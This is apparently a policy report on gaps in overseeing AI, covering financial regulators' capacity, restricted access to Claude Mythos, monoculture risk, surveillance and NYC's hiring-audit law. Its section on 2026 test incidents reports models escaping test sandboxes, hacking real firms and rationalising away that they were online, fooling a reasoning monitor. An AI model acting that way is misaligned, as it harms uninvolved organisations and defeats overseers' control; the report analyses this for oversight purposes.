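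The evidence of harm from AI-drafted reports is mostly individual errors. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The Federation of American Scientists points out that defence lawyers could raise such a mistake for years whenever that officer testifies. An invented detail could do far more damage to a suspect, but none of these audits traces a wrongful charge or conviction to an AI draft. The lack of known victims is only weak evidence of safety, because a defendant would struggle to show where a false sentence came from if the police kept no draft.

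It is also unclear whether small bodies cause more harm than large ones. The clearest breaches came from Berkeley, which has more than 100,000 residents, and the state of Illinois, both of which have far more staff than a town of 8,000. But both had also looked for breaches. If outside agencies had misused the plate data of a town that never checked its logs, this evidence would probably include no known problems there.

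## Oversight gaps among regulators and states

A town that never checks its plate-reader logs still has some protection if a stronger body checks the vendor, as the Illinois secretary of state did with Flock. Regulators, audit offices and government testing institutes can provide this second layer of oversight. They can often demand records that a town or a small bank would never get, and compare many users of the same product. But many of them are also short of oversight capacity.

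In finance, firms and their regulators can both fail to check AI models for bias. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 65 per cent of 263 financial firms said they did not monitor their AI models for bias, and that only 5 per cent of financial authorities collected data on it. A small bank might buy a credit-scoring model that wrongly rejects applicants from one region. If the bank doesn't check for bias and its supervisor doesn't ask about it, only the rejected applicants have any evidence, and each of them sees only their own refusal.

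### What financial authorities know about AI

The Cambridge centre surveyed 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026, including 130 central banks and other financial authorities, along with financial firms and AI vendors. The survey's count of 151 jurisdictions includes every country where any respondent operates, not just those whose regulators replied. Only two of the authorities were in North America. Taking part was voluntary, and authorities interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, so the actual situation may be worse than the survey found.

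Of the about 120 authorities that answered a question on the data they collect, 24 per cent collected data on how firms were adopting AI, 34 per cent planned to start within two years, and 43 per cent had no such plans. Fewer collected data on particular risks. Although 57 per cent of authorities counted AI-driven cyberattacks among the main risks, only 13 per cent collected data on AI-related cyber risks and defences.

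Only 18 per cent collected data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers, which a single bank can hardly see for itself. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* describes a ransomware attack in July 2024 on one technology company that served small banks across rural India. The attack disrupted payments at nearly 300 institutions. Each bank knew its own supplier, but only someone looking at all the banks could have noticed that they shared it. The same would be true if 300 banks bought one faulty AI model.

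The survey also asked authorities what held back their monitoring of AI. It grouped them by their country's World Bank income classification, with high-income countries counted as advanced economies and all others as emerging or developing.

| Constraint on monitoring AI | Advanced economies (51 authorities) | Emerging and developing economies (79) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited internal expertise or resources | 57% | 75% |
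| Too little technical expertise in AI | 41% | 62% |
| Poor tools, infrastructure or data standards | 35% | 48% |
| Too little funding | 20% | 38% |
| No clear mandate or legal authority | 22% | 29% |
| Legal or jurisdictional uncertainty | 25% | 24% |
| Reluctant or unresponsive firms | 8% | 8% |
| No major constraints | 20% | 15% |

Authorities in poorer countries are much more likely to lack staff and money, but legal obstacles are about as common in rich countries. The seven-point difference on mandates could easily be chance in samples this small. Sending poorer regulators money and trainers would therefore address most of what separates them from richer ones, but it would not help an authority that lacks the legal power to inspect AI systems.

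The low figure for unresponsive firms is weak evidence of cooperation, because most of these authorities do not collect data on AI at all and so give firms no request to refuse. Banks do, however, have more reason to answer a body that can take away their licence than vendors had to answer the American cities whose basic questions they refused.

Some of these weaknesses predate the current AI boom. In an IMF survey of 51 emerging and developing countries, 68 per cent of central banks or supervisors had no specialised unit for cyber and technology risk, and nearly two-thirds did not require firms to test their cyber defences (World Economic Forum, 2023). Some will have caught up since, but a supervisor without a technology unit has no specialist team to assign AI oversight to.

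### Using AI and supervising it

In the Cambridge survey's most quoted result, 48 per cent of authorities were only exploring AI or not using it at all. In advanced economies, 76 per cent had at least reached the pilot stage, compared with 37 per cent elsewhere. Uptake of AI agents was 28 per cent among regulators, while 52 per cent of firms were using or piloting them. The report argues that regulators must adopt agents to keep up.

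The survey's own figures give reason to doubt the assumption that a regulator's use of AI is a sign that it can supervise AI. Just over half of all the authorities surveyed were at least piloting AI, but under a quarter collected data on its use by the firms they oversee.

Using AI and supervising its use take different skills. A regulator whose staff summarise complaints with a chatbot learns something about chatbots, but little about whether a bank's lending model is fair. Another regulator might use no AI but require every bank to submit its loan decisions and repayment records once a year. A statistician could then use a spreadsheet to find a region where good borrowers keep getting refused. The second regulator would appear less advanced in the survey because it uses no AI, but it would supervise banks better.

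Using AI can weaken a regulator's checks. OpenAI supplied models to 76 per cent of the financial firms and 48 per cent of the authorities, so a regulator might review one model's work with a closely related model and miss the mistakes they share. In a summary of their G20 work included by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, World Bank staff warn that automated tools alone do not make supervision effective.

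A regulator's own adoption of AI still gives some indication of its ability to oversee banks' AI. A shortage of engineers and usable data will hold back both adoption and oversight, and an official who has never seen an AI agent go wrong may not know what to ask a bank about its agents. According to World Bank staff, the developing-country authorities with the most advanced uses had generally been experimenting for six to eight years. A regulator starting now has much less time if its banks expect to have agents in service next year.

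### Who checks the regulator

National audit offices examine whether public bodies spend money properly and do their jobs, and they usually report to parliament. They can therefore check a ministry's AI directly, or check the regulator responsible for overseeing other organisations' AI.

Auditing a regulator can take little technical skill. An auditor can ask which firms use AI for lending, who at the regulator reads the firms' test results, and when the regulator last made a firm change a model. At the 43 per cent of authorities with no plans to collect data on adoption, the first question might be enough to reveal a gap in oversight. An auditor needs more skill when the regulator produces extensive test results, because the auditor then has to judge whether the tests were any good.

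Auditing the AI itself is much slower. Suppose an audit office has one specialist, who can examine about eight systems a year at six weeks each. Large US federal agencies listed an average of 211 AI uses each in 2025, so the specialist would need about 26 years to get through one agency. By then, the agency would have replaced nearly all of the listed systems. The office therefore has to pick the few systems that could do serious harm. It also depends on the agency's list being complete and on records that others chose to keep, a problem that Austin's city auditors had with the police cameras.

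### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Even regulators with plenty of staff and money can have oversight gaps. The US Federal Reserve, for example, could not use an AI model that it had warned banks about for at least three months in 2026.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and decided not to release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company instead gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. It named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. JPMorganChase was the only bank it named.

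On the same day, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve privately briefed the heads of five of the country's most important banks, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. The governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said in April that the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open", Computer Weekly reported. FinDev Gateway, which serves people working on financial services for the poor, asked whether any of this protection would reach small lenders and mobile-money companies in developing countries. In May the IMF warned that attackers might target regions with weaker defences, leaving poorer countries disproportionately exposed, according to The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026).

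*Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 May that the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator had paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems. The pause was probably sensible, since the same bank engineers would have had to prepare for the examiners and fix the flaws. But it also meant that supervisors were checking less just when they thought the danger had grown.

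British banks waited longer. On 29 May, more than seven weeks after the announcement, Bailey said they still had no access. According to Reuters, he said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". Computer Weekly wrote that British banks had received access at the end of April, but Bailey's account is more reliable because he was speaking later and on the record.

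In June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a reasonable way to ration a dangerous tool, but it works against small states. If the payment system failed in a country of five million people, it could stop every wage there and still affect far fewer than 100 million people.

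The Federal Reserve was still waiting for access on 15 July, when its new chairman, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that he was asking for access to Mythos and other advanced models for the Fed and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said, according to CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). This seems to conflict with the report by Noonan and colleagues, whose unnamed sources said that regulators were testing the new technology in May, though they may have been testing other models.

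By October, organisations no longer needed an invitation to the project. Anthropic opened three tiers of access to its most capable models, including a newer Mythos, for security teams that apply and qualify. It is less clear how well this works outside the United States. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, describes access to the newer model as limited to American organisations in September.

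### What the missing access cost

Anthropic had good reason to withhold the model, because a general release would have given it to attackers on the same day as everyone else. But withholding it created an unusual oversight gap. The central banks and supervisors responsible for payment systems were exposed to the model's capabilities but could not use it to assess their exposure.

The head start was also short, because the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do similar work about five months later. The Federal Reserve had no access for more than three of those months.

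How much this mattered depends partly on which software had the flaws. Much of a central bank's software is widely used elsewhere, and the project's partners were already repairing it. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from staff of the Bank for International Settlements, reports that monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the announcement. A small central bank benefits from those fixes without using Mythos itself, if it installs the updates. But the partners' fixes don't cover software written only for that bank, such as a payment system that a local contractor built 20 years ago.

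A central bank waiting for Mythos could have started some of the work with other models. CNBC suggested it was unclear whether the Fed could start on its vulnerabilities without Mythos, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only weeks later. GPT-5.5 slightly outscored Mythos on the hardest of the UK AI Security Institute's short hacking tasks, by 71.4 per cent to 68.6 per cent, and both models took over an entire simulated company network in some of their attempts. OpenAI's safeguards may have blocked some of this work for ordinary customers.

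A small authority might not have been able to do much with Mythos in any case. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that one full simulated attack with it costs $5,000 to $10,000 in computing. The UK institute gave each model ten attempts at its simulated network, and at that rate ten attempts at a real one would cost $50,000 to $100,000. The authority would also need staff to act on the results. If the model found 200 flaws in a small central bank's payment software, and each took an engineer two days to confirm and repair, two engineers would be busy for most of a year. Anthropic's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company says the bottleneck has since moved from finding flaws to verifying and fixing them.

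Access should still have come sooner for the bodies that could use it. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England are prominent institutions, yet neither Warsh nor Bailey could say clearly who was delaying access. It is harder to say how far to extend access beyond them. Adding one authority from each of about 190 countries would have nearly quintupled the original group of about 50, and every new account is another place from which attackers could steal access. About 200 organisations had Mythos after the June expansion, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools.

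### States with and without a testing institute

Most of what outsiders knew about Mythos from independent testing came from one government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, which published its evaluation on 13 April, six days after the announcement. Aldasoro and colleagues relied on its results to describe what the model could do, as did FinDev Gateway's guide for small lenders. A finance ministry with no testers of its own could read the same results for free.

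Those results describe the model and cannot show whether a particular country's payment system would survive it. Having an institute also did not get the model to the institutions that needed it. Weeks after Britain's testers had finished their first evaluation, Bailey said that British banks were still waiting for access. An institute gives a state valuable information about what is coming, but the state's banks may be no better defended.

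Few poorer states have even that much. Governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 with ten founding members, including the European Union. Kenya was the only member that was not a rich country or a bloc of mostly rich ones. Institutes in wealthy states can be fragile too. The director of CAISI, the American testing centre, resigned in July 2026, three months after the government chose him.

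Testing a model before release requires early access to it. The United States has an advantage in getting this access that no small state can match, because many leading developers are American. The US government announced in early May that it would have access to large technology companies' new models to evaluate them before release, The Star reported. The executive order President Trump signed in June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

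Other countries benefit if American testers find a dangerous hacking skill and the developer adds a safeguard, because the hosted model becomes safer for everyone who uses it. But a health ministry in Nairobi would still have to test for itself whether the model gives sound medical advice in Swahili, and it would normally start on the day of release. A state that is not told the American results also cannot tell whether a model passed its tests easily or only just. These limits apply equally to countries that buy American AI through the export programme.

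Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that operators of the most important financial systems could help test new models before release, and that international initiatives could support countries with fewer resources. That would help a central bank whose own systems are at risk, but the developer and, in practice, the US government would have to agree.

The US government can withdraw access to AI models quickly. A foreign supervisor that had started testing Fable 5 on 11 June would have lost access the next day, when the export-control order led Anthropic to switch the model off. When the government began to relent two weeks later, it let some American companies have Mythos first (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

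## How an oversight gap could lead to large-scale harm

If a call sorter fails in one town, it harms people who call from that town. The argument that oversight gaps could lead to much larger harm has four premises:

1. Recipients are obtaining AI systems that can cause serious harm.
2. Recipients with little oversight capacity notice fewer faults and intrusions than better-equipped organisations would.
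3. Many recipients rely on the same few models, so they share the same faults.
4. Harm can spread from a recipient to people and organisations that never used the system.

Not every disaster requires all four premises to hold. A thief with one stolen account does not need a shared fault to cause harm, and the same fault in a thousand hospitals could do enormous harm without spreading beyond them. The evidence for each premise also depends on how the harm would come about.

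| Premise | Same fault in many services | Stolen or misused access | Surveillance or force without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems reach recipients | Documented in hospitals | Documented | Documented for surveillance |
| Recipients or their overseers miss problems | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Recipients share models or suppliers | Documented | Documented for ordinary software | Documented |
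| Harm spreads on a large scale | Projection | Projection, with small cases | Projection, with cases of misused surveillance |

The second premise is weaker than the table suggests, because it compares recipients with stronger organisations. Many recipients have missed faults, but stronger organisations might have missed them too. Independent American hospitals test their predictive AI less often than hospitals in larger systems do, but the small Californian towns in the grand jury's review audited their plate readers about as well as nearby cities did.

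### The same fault in many services

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that operators of American infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. The paper warns that a faulty AI control system could cut off a city's power or water, and that as AI replaces staff, fewer people will be there to step in. These warnings concern possible failures rather than ones that have happened.

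Dangerous uses may not be spreading so quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI use lags decades behind innovation in many fields, largely because complex models are hard to test for every situation. This is more reassuring about power station controls than about generative AI, which most American hospitals already use.

Epic's sepsis alarm is the best documented case of a fault in one supplier's tool spreading to many institutions. The alarm performed poorly, and hundreds of hospitals had it before anyone published an independent test. Doctors could still diagnose sepsis without the alarm, so the number of patients it harmed is unknown.

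Buying from different providers gives less protection than it seems to. Research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that language models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell exactly together. These correlations probably overstate the problem, because two good forecasters who give an event a 30 per cent chance make the same error if it happens, even though neither is flawed.

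Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that developers cannot predict the effects of a "monoculture", in which many organisations use the same model, by testing the model before release, because the effects depend on how many organisations use it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who proved that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgments would.

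Sharing a model can make the worst year much worse even if the average amount of harm stays the same. Suppose that 1,000 towns each have a different call sorter, and that each sorter has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. On average, ten towns a year will have a failure, and their neighbours can take their calls. If all the towns share one sorter with the same 1 per cent chance, the average is still ten, but the failures all fall in about one year in 100, when every town loses its sorter at once and no neighbour can help. A shared model may also be better tested. If that cut its chance of failure to 0.2 per cent, the average would fall to two towns a year, but the worst year would be just as bad. Monoculture is therefore mainly a reason to prepare for the worst year, for instance by keeping enough dispatchers to answer calls without the sorter.

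### A thousand agencies

Suppose a thousand agencies use a model with the same hidden fault, and each has a 20 per cent chance of noticing it within a year. About 200 will notice. If they have no way to report the fault, they will protect only themselves, and the other 800 will keep using the faulty model. If they can report it, a single detection can protect all thousand, especially if the model is hosted and the provider can correct it for everyone.

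A group of weak checkers can be very effective if its members report what they find. If n agencies each have an independent chance p of noticing a fault, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at only 1 per cent, the chance that a thousand agencies would all miss the fault is about one in 23,000.

That calculation assumes the agencies check in different ways. If they all use the same automated test, which has a 20 per cent chance of finding the fault, then either all of them find it or none do.

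| Situation | Agencies protected | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks, no reporting | About 200 | Almost zero |
| Separate checks, and half of the other agencies act on a report | About 600 | Almost zero |
| Separate checks, and everyone acts on a report | 1,000 | Almost zero |
| One shared check | 1,000 or none | 80% |

AI checkers are particularly likely to miss the same things. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent working alone. The usual formula for the effective number of forecasters is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, here about 0.68. Raising N from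 ten to a thousand increases the result only from 1.4 to about 1.5. Forecasting differs from finding faults, so this is a rough guide, but a thousand towns that ask the same chatbot to check their call sorters may find few more faults than one town would.

The agencies also need a reason to report. An agency that finds a fault has to work out that the model, not its own staff, is to blame, and then spend time writing a report for the benefit of others. Aldasoro and colleagues similarly argue that when many institutions share the same code or supplier, each gains less from finding and disclosing a software flaw than the whole system does, so they may do too little of both. Somebody also has to verify reports, since a false alarm could lead 999 agencies to switch off a tool that works.

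### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026 one company's disclosure helped to uncover a fault shared by several of the world's best-resourced AI developers. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that some of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations.

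In these tests the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but the environment, built by a testing contractor called Irregular, was online. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that Claude had not been targeting, and Claude used the company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems. This is a small real-world example of the fourth premise, since the harm spread to organisations with no connection to the test.

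Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular says all the relevant developers had received a warning by the end of the month. On 5 August Meta confirmed an incident, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes to a configuration error. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and that Irregular blamed the same security problems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident of its own, from January, which its first search had missed. The fault had therefore existed for about six months before these companies looked for it.

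These incidents are a serious objection to an argument that focuses on weak recipients. Katie Moussouris, founder of the company Luta Security, asked "what chance do the rest of organizations and governments have" if the leading developers cannot contain their own models (Osmonbekov 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal that its models would behave this badly. The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. In a trial, a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

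Giving every town a developer's staff and tools would therefore not guarantee control. But those resources helped Anthropic a great deal once it knew what to look for. It stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and later searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A town that learned its AI agent had been attacking strangers might have no transcripts to search.

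The incidents also suggest a simpler form of protection, which is to limit what an agent can reach. A small recipient can do this even if it cannot predict what the agent will do. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have taken far less skill than judging whether a model was reckless. The victims could also have protected themselves better, since the models got in with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Two of the companies had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them. The incidents happened in hacking tests with the usual safeguards off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

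### Stolen or misused access

A weakly guarded recipient or contractor can expose a model that its provider has tried to restrict. In April 2026 a group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, adds that the group got in through a vendor's systems and that Anthropic had since revoked its access. The unauthorised access is well documented, but there is no sign that it led to an attack.

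One agency that reports a fault can protect all the others, but one careless agency can endanger them all by letting a model be stolen. If each organisation with access to a restricted model has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control of it in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 40 per cent for 50 organisations and 87 per cent for 200. Those are roughly the numbers of organisations that had Mythos before and after the June expansion. Finding the few worst-protected accounts helps more than raising the average level of security. A provider can also limit the damage from a stolen account by closing it quickly, but that does not help once somebody has stolen the weights.

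Attackers do not need the best model. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack costs about a fifth as much with several other frontier models as with Mythos Preview, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. An attacker needs only one way into any of the systems, every one of which a defender has to protect all the time. Criminals are already using AI in a growing number of attacks, sometimes through illicitly resold access.

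It is less clear that such attacks will cause national-scale harm. The ransomware attack on the Indian banks' shared supplier shows that one weak company can affect hundreds of institutions, but it targeted ordinary software. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), in a letter to Meta about the test incidents, warned that a future model could compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems. A long national power failure caused by AI in a weak recipient's hands is still a projection.

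### Surveillance and force

When a government or police force misuses AI, the oversight gap that matters is in the courts, legislatures and auditors that should restrain it, since those using the system may understand it well. In documented cases, Ecuador shared emergency-camera footage with an intelligence agency, and Berkeley's plate-reader data was searched for immigration purposes. Pilz and colleagues also say that AI already causes harm by helping to suppress minorities and political views.

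AI could make such misuse much larger by removing the need for most of the staff. Suppose a city has 4,000 cameras and an officer can watch ten screens at once. Watching every camera around the clock would take 400 officers at a time, or about 1,700 across all shifts, and any of them could refuse an order or talk to a journalist. If a system watched every screen and alerted a dozen officers, the city would avoid most of the staffing cost, and far fewer people would be able to refuse or speak out.

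A government that wants to crush a protest needs many soldiers or police to obey it, and crackdowns have sometimes failed because they refused. If machines could do most of the work, such refusals would be a much weaker check. Misuse of surveillance is documented, but rule by force with only a few human helpers is a projection.

Shared suppliers can reduce this danger as well as increase it. Flock stopped Californian police from sharing license plate data nationwide by changing one setting. But a supplier can do that only while it controls the system, and a government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can ignore the supplier.

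### Restriction and resilience

One response to all three paths is to keep powerful AI away from recipients that cannot oversee it. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) points out that restricting access reduces the risk of misuse but also limits defensive uses, and that groups with little access may be unable to use AI to protect themselves. Even the Federal Reserve faced a long wait for Mythos, and a small country's central bank is likely to wait longer.

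Restriction also leaves more power with those who keep access. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites concerns that over-regulation could entrench some groups and values at the expense of others. This objection is particularly strong for surveillance, because a rule reserving the best tools for states with strong technical capacity would favour some of the governments most able to abuse them.

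Whether restricting access to AI makes sense depends on the danger. It is a poor remedy for a faulty discharge-summary tool, because the hospital would lose the tool's benefits when it could instead test the tool or limit its use. Restriction makes more sense for a new hacking skill, but only until an open model has that skill too. After that, restricting hosted access mainly hinders honest users.

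Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that does not depend only on aligning models or stopping their spread. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, "the most neglected component today" and say it must become central. For the town, resilience might mean dispatchers who can work without the call sorter. For a bank, it might mean copies of its records that an intruder cannot reach. Such measures help whether the cause is a faulty model, a thief or a flood, so they are worthwhile even if much of the argument about AI turns out to be wrong.

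But the recipients with the largest oversight gaps also tend to lack the money for resilience measures such as spare dispatchers and backups. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* favors resilience over restrictions on releases, but acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it. Resilience also does little against a government that spies on its critics, unless it includes courts and a press that can resist that government.

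### Using the lag to prepare

The capability lag could give defenders time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between a developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible users. During this period, the developer tells governments what it has found, and defenders use the new model to fix their weaknesses, as Project Glasswing's partners did with software flaws. Governments can also control other things an attacker needs. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would help even if knowledge of how to build a pathogen had spread.

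How well this works depends on whether defenders can finish in time. The table below applies if everyone gets access to the new model or its fixes on the first day. A lag of 20 weeks is close to recent estimates for hacking skills.

| Defender | Repair time | Exposed after a 20-week lag | Exposed after an 8-week lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | 4 weeks | Not at all | Not at all |
| Bank with a security team | 16 weeks | Not at all | 8 weeks |
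| Water utility with one technician | 24 weeks | 4 weeks | 16 weeks |

A shorter lag hurts slow defenders first, then quite capable ones. Waiting for access also leaves defenders less time. If the bank had to wait 13 weeks, about as long as the Federal Reserve had already waited by mid-July, it would have only seven weeks of a 20-week lag left and would be exposed for nine weeks. Defenders also have more work to do. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the number of critical software flaws catalogued each day rose from about ten in 2022–25 to almost 20 after 1 April 2026, though they caution that AI may not explain all of the increase.

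The lag can be shorter for a determined attacker than the published estimates suggest. Goemans and colleagues note that a weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by using more computing power on each task. With one such technique, a small open model performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. An attacker might pay for the extra computing power to break into a payment system, even if not to break into a town hall's computers.

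Even a long lag may not help in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments prepare ways to restrict such dangerous capabilities, including a joint pause by developers. A pause is likely to work only while few developers have the capability, so a short lag also leaves governments little time to agree on one. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) proposes continually building society's ability to adapt. This is more realistic for slow recipients than rushing to respond to each new model, because a utility that needs 24 weeks to repair its systems cannot wait until the next model is announced to hire a second technician.

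## Legal duties placed on recipients

A water utility that keeps putting off hiring a second technician may hire one sooner if the law requires it to check its AI. Such a duty has four parts: a rule that says what the recipient must do, a test or record that provides evidence that it did so, an inspector who examines the evidence, and a penalty that makes neglect more expensive than compliance.

Suppose a proper test costs $3,000 and the fine for skipping it is $20,000. If the inspector catches one offender in ten, skipping the test costs $2,000 on average, so a recipient that thinks only about money will skip it. If the inspector catches one in five, the average cost rises to $4,000 and testing is cheaper. But if the inspector cannot tell a good test from a bad one, the cheapest choice is a worthless test for $500. A town with nobody who can run a test may also pay the fine and still not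 test anything.

Four existing designs fill in these parts differently.

| Design | Who has the duty | Test or record | Inspector | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | A yearly bias audit, a published summary and notice to candidates | A city agency | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
| EU AI Act | Organisations that use high-risk AI | Human oversight, monitoring and logs | National authorities | Fines |
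| US federal memoranda | Federal agencies | An inventory, tests and monitoring | Officials in the agency and the White House budget office | Having to stop using the system |
| City surveillance ordinances | Police and other city departments | A policy on use and an annual report | The city council | Loss of the council's approval |

### Bias audits in New York City

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, covers tools that score or sort candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results on its website. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) also requires employers to give candidates at least ten business days' notice of what the tool will assess.

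*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) illustrates the main measure of bias with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

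Employers also have great freedom to decide whether the law covers them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit.

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for evidence of compliance by 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

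These figures do not measure how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool, may think the law does not cover its tool, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was also mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city's job market.

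Some employers probably hid bad results. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. A lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines, which total at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

By November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had collected 116 audits, 53 per cent of which contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386, but the results are compatible because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53 per cent even if only one is low.

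Many of the audits were poor evidence about bias in either direction. In 83 per cent of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If all these applicants belonged to the group in question, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28 per cent if they resembled the other applicants. Some auditors without real applicant data made up scores with a random number generator, which cannot show how a tool treats people. The rules also let employers pool their data, so an employer can post an audit with little or no information about its own candidates.

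### What the inspector missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller examined this enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

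The department had reviewed 32 companies' bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 companies had at least tried to comply by publishing audits, so the department's review missed any employer that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because most of the test complaints were misrouted and a rejected candidate may not know that a tool was used.

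Lack of capacity explains part of the failure. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the administration that passed the law had provided no new resources. But according to DLA Piper, the department also did not follow its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when it judged possible violations.

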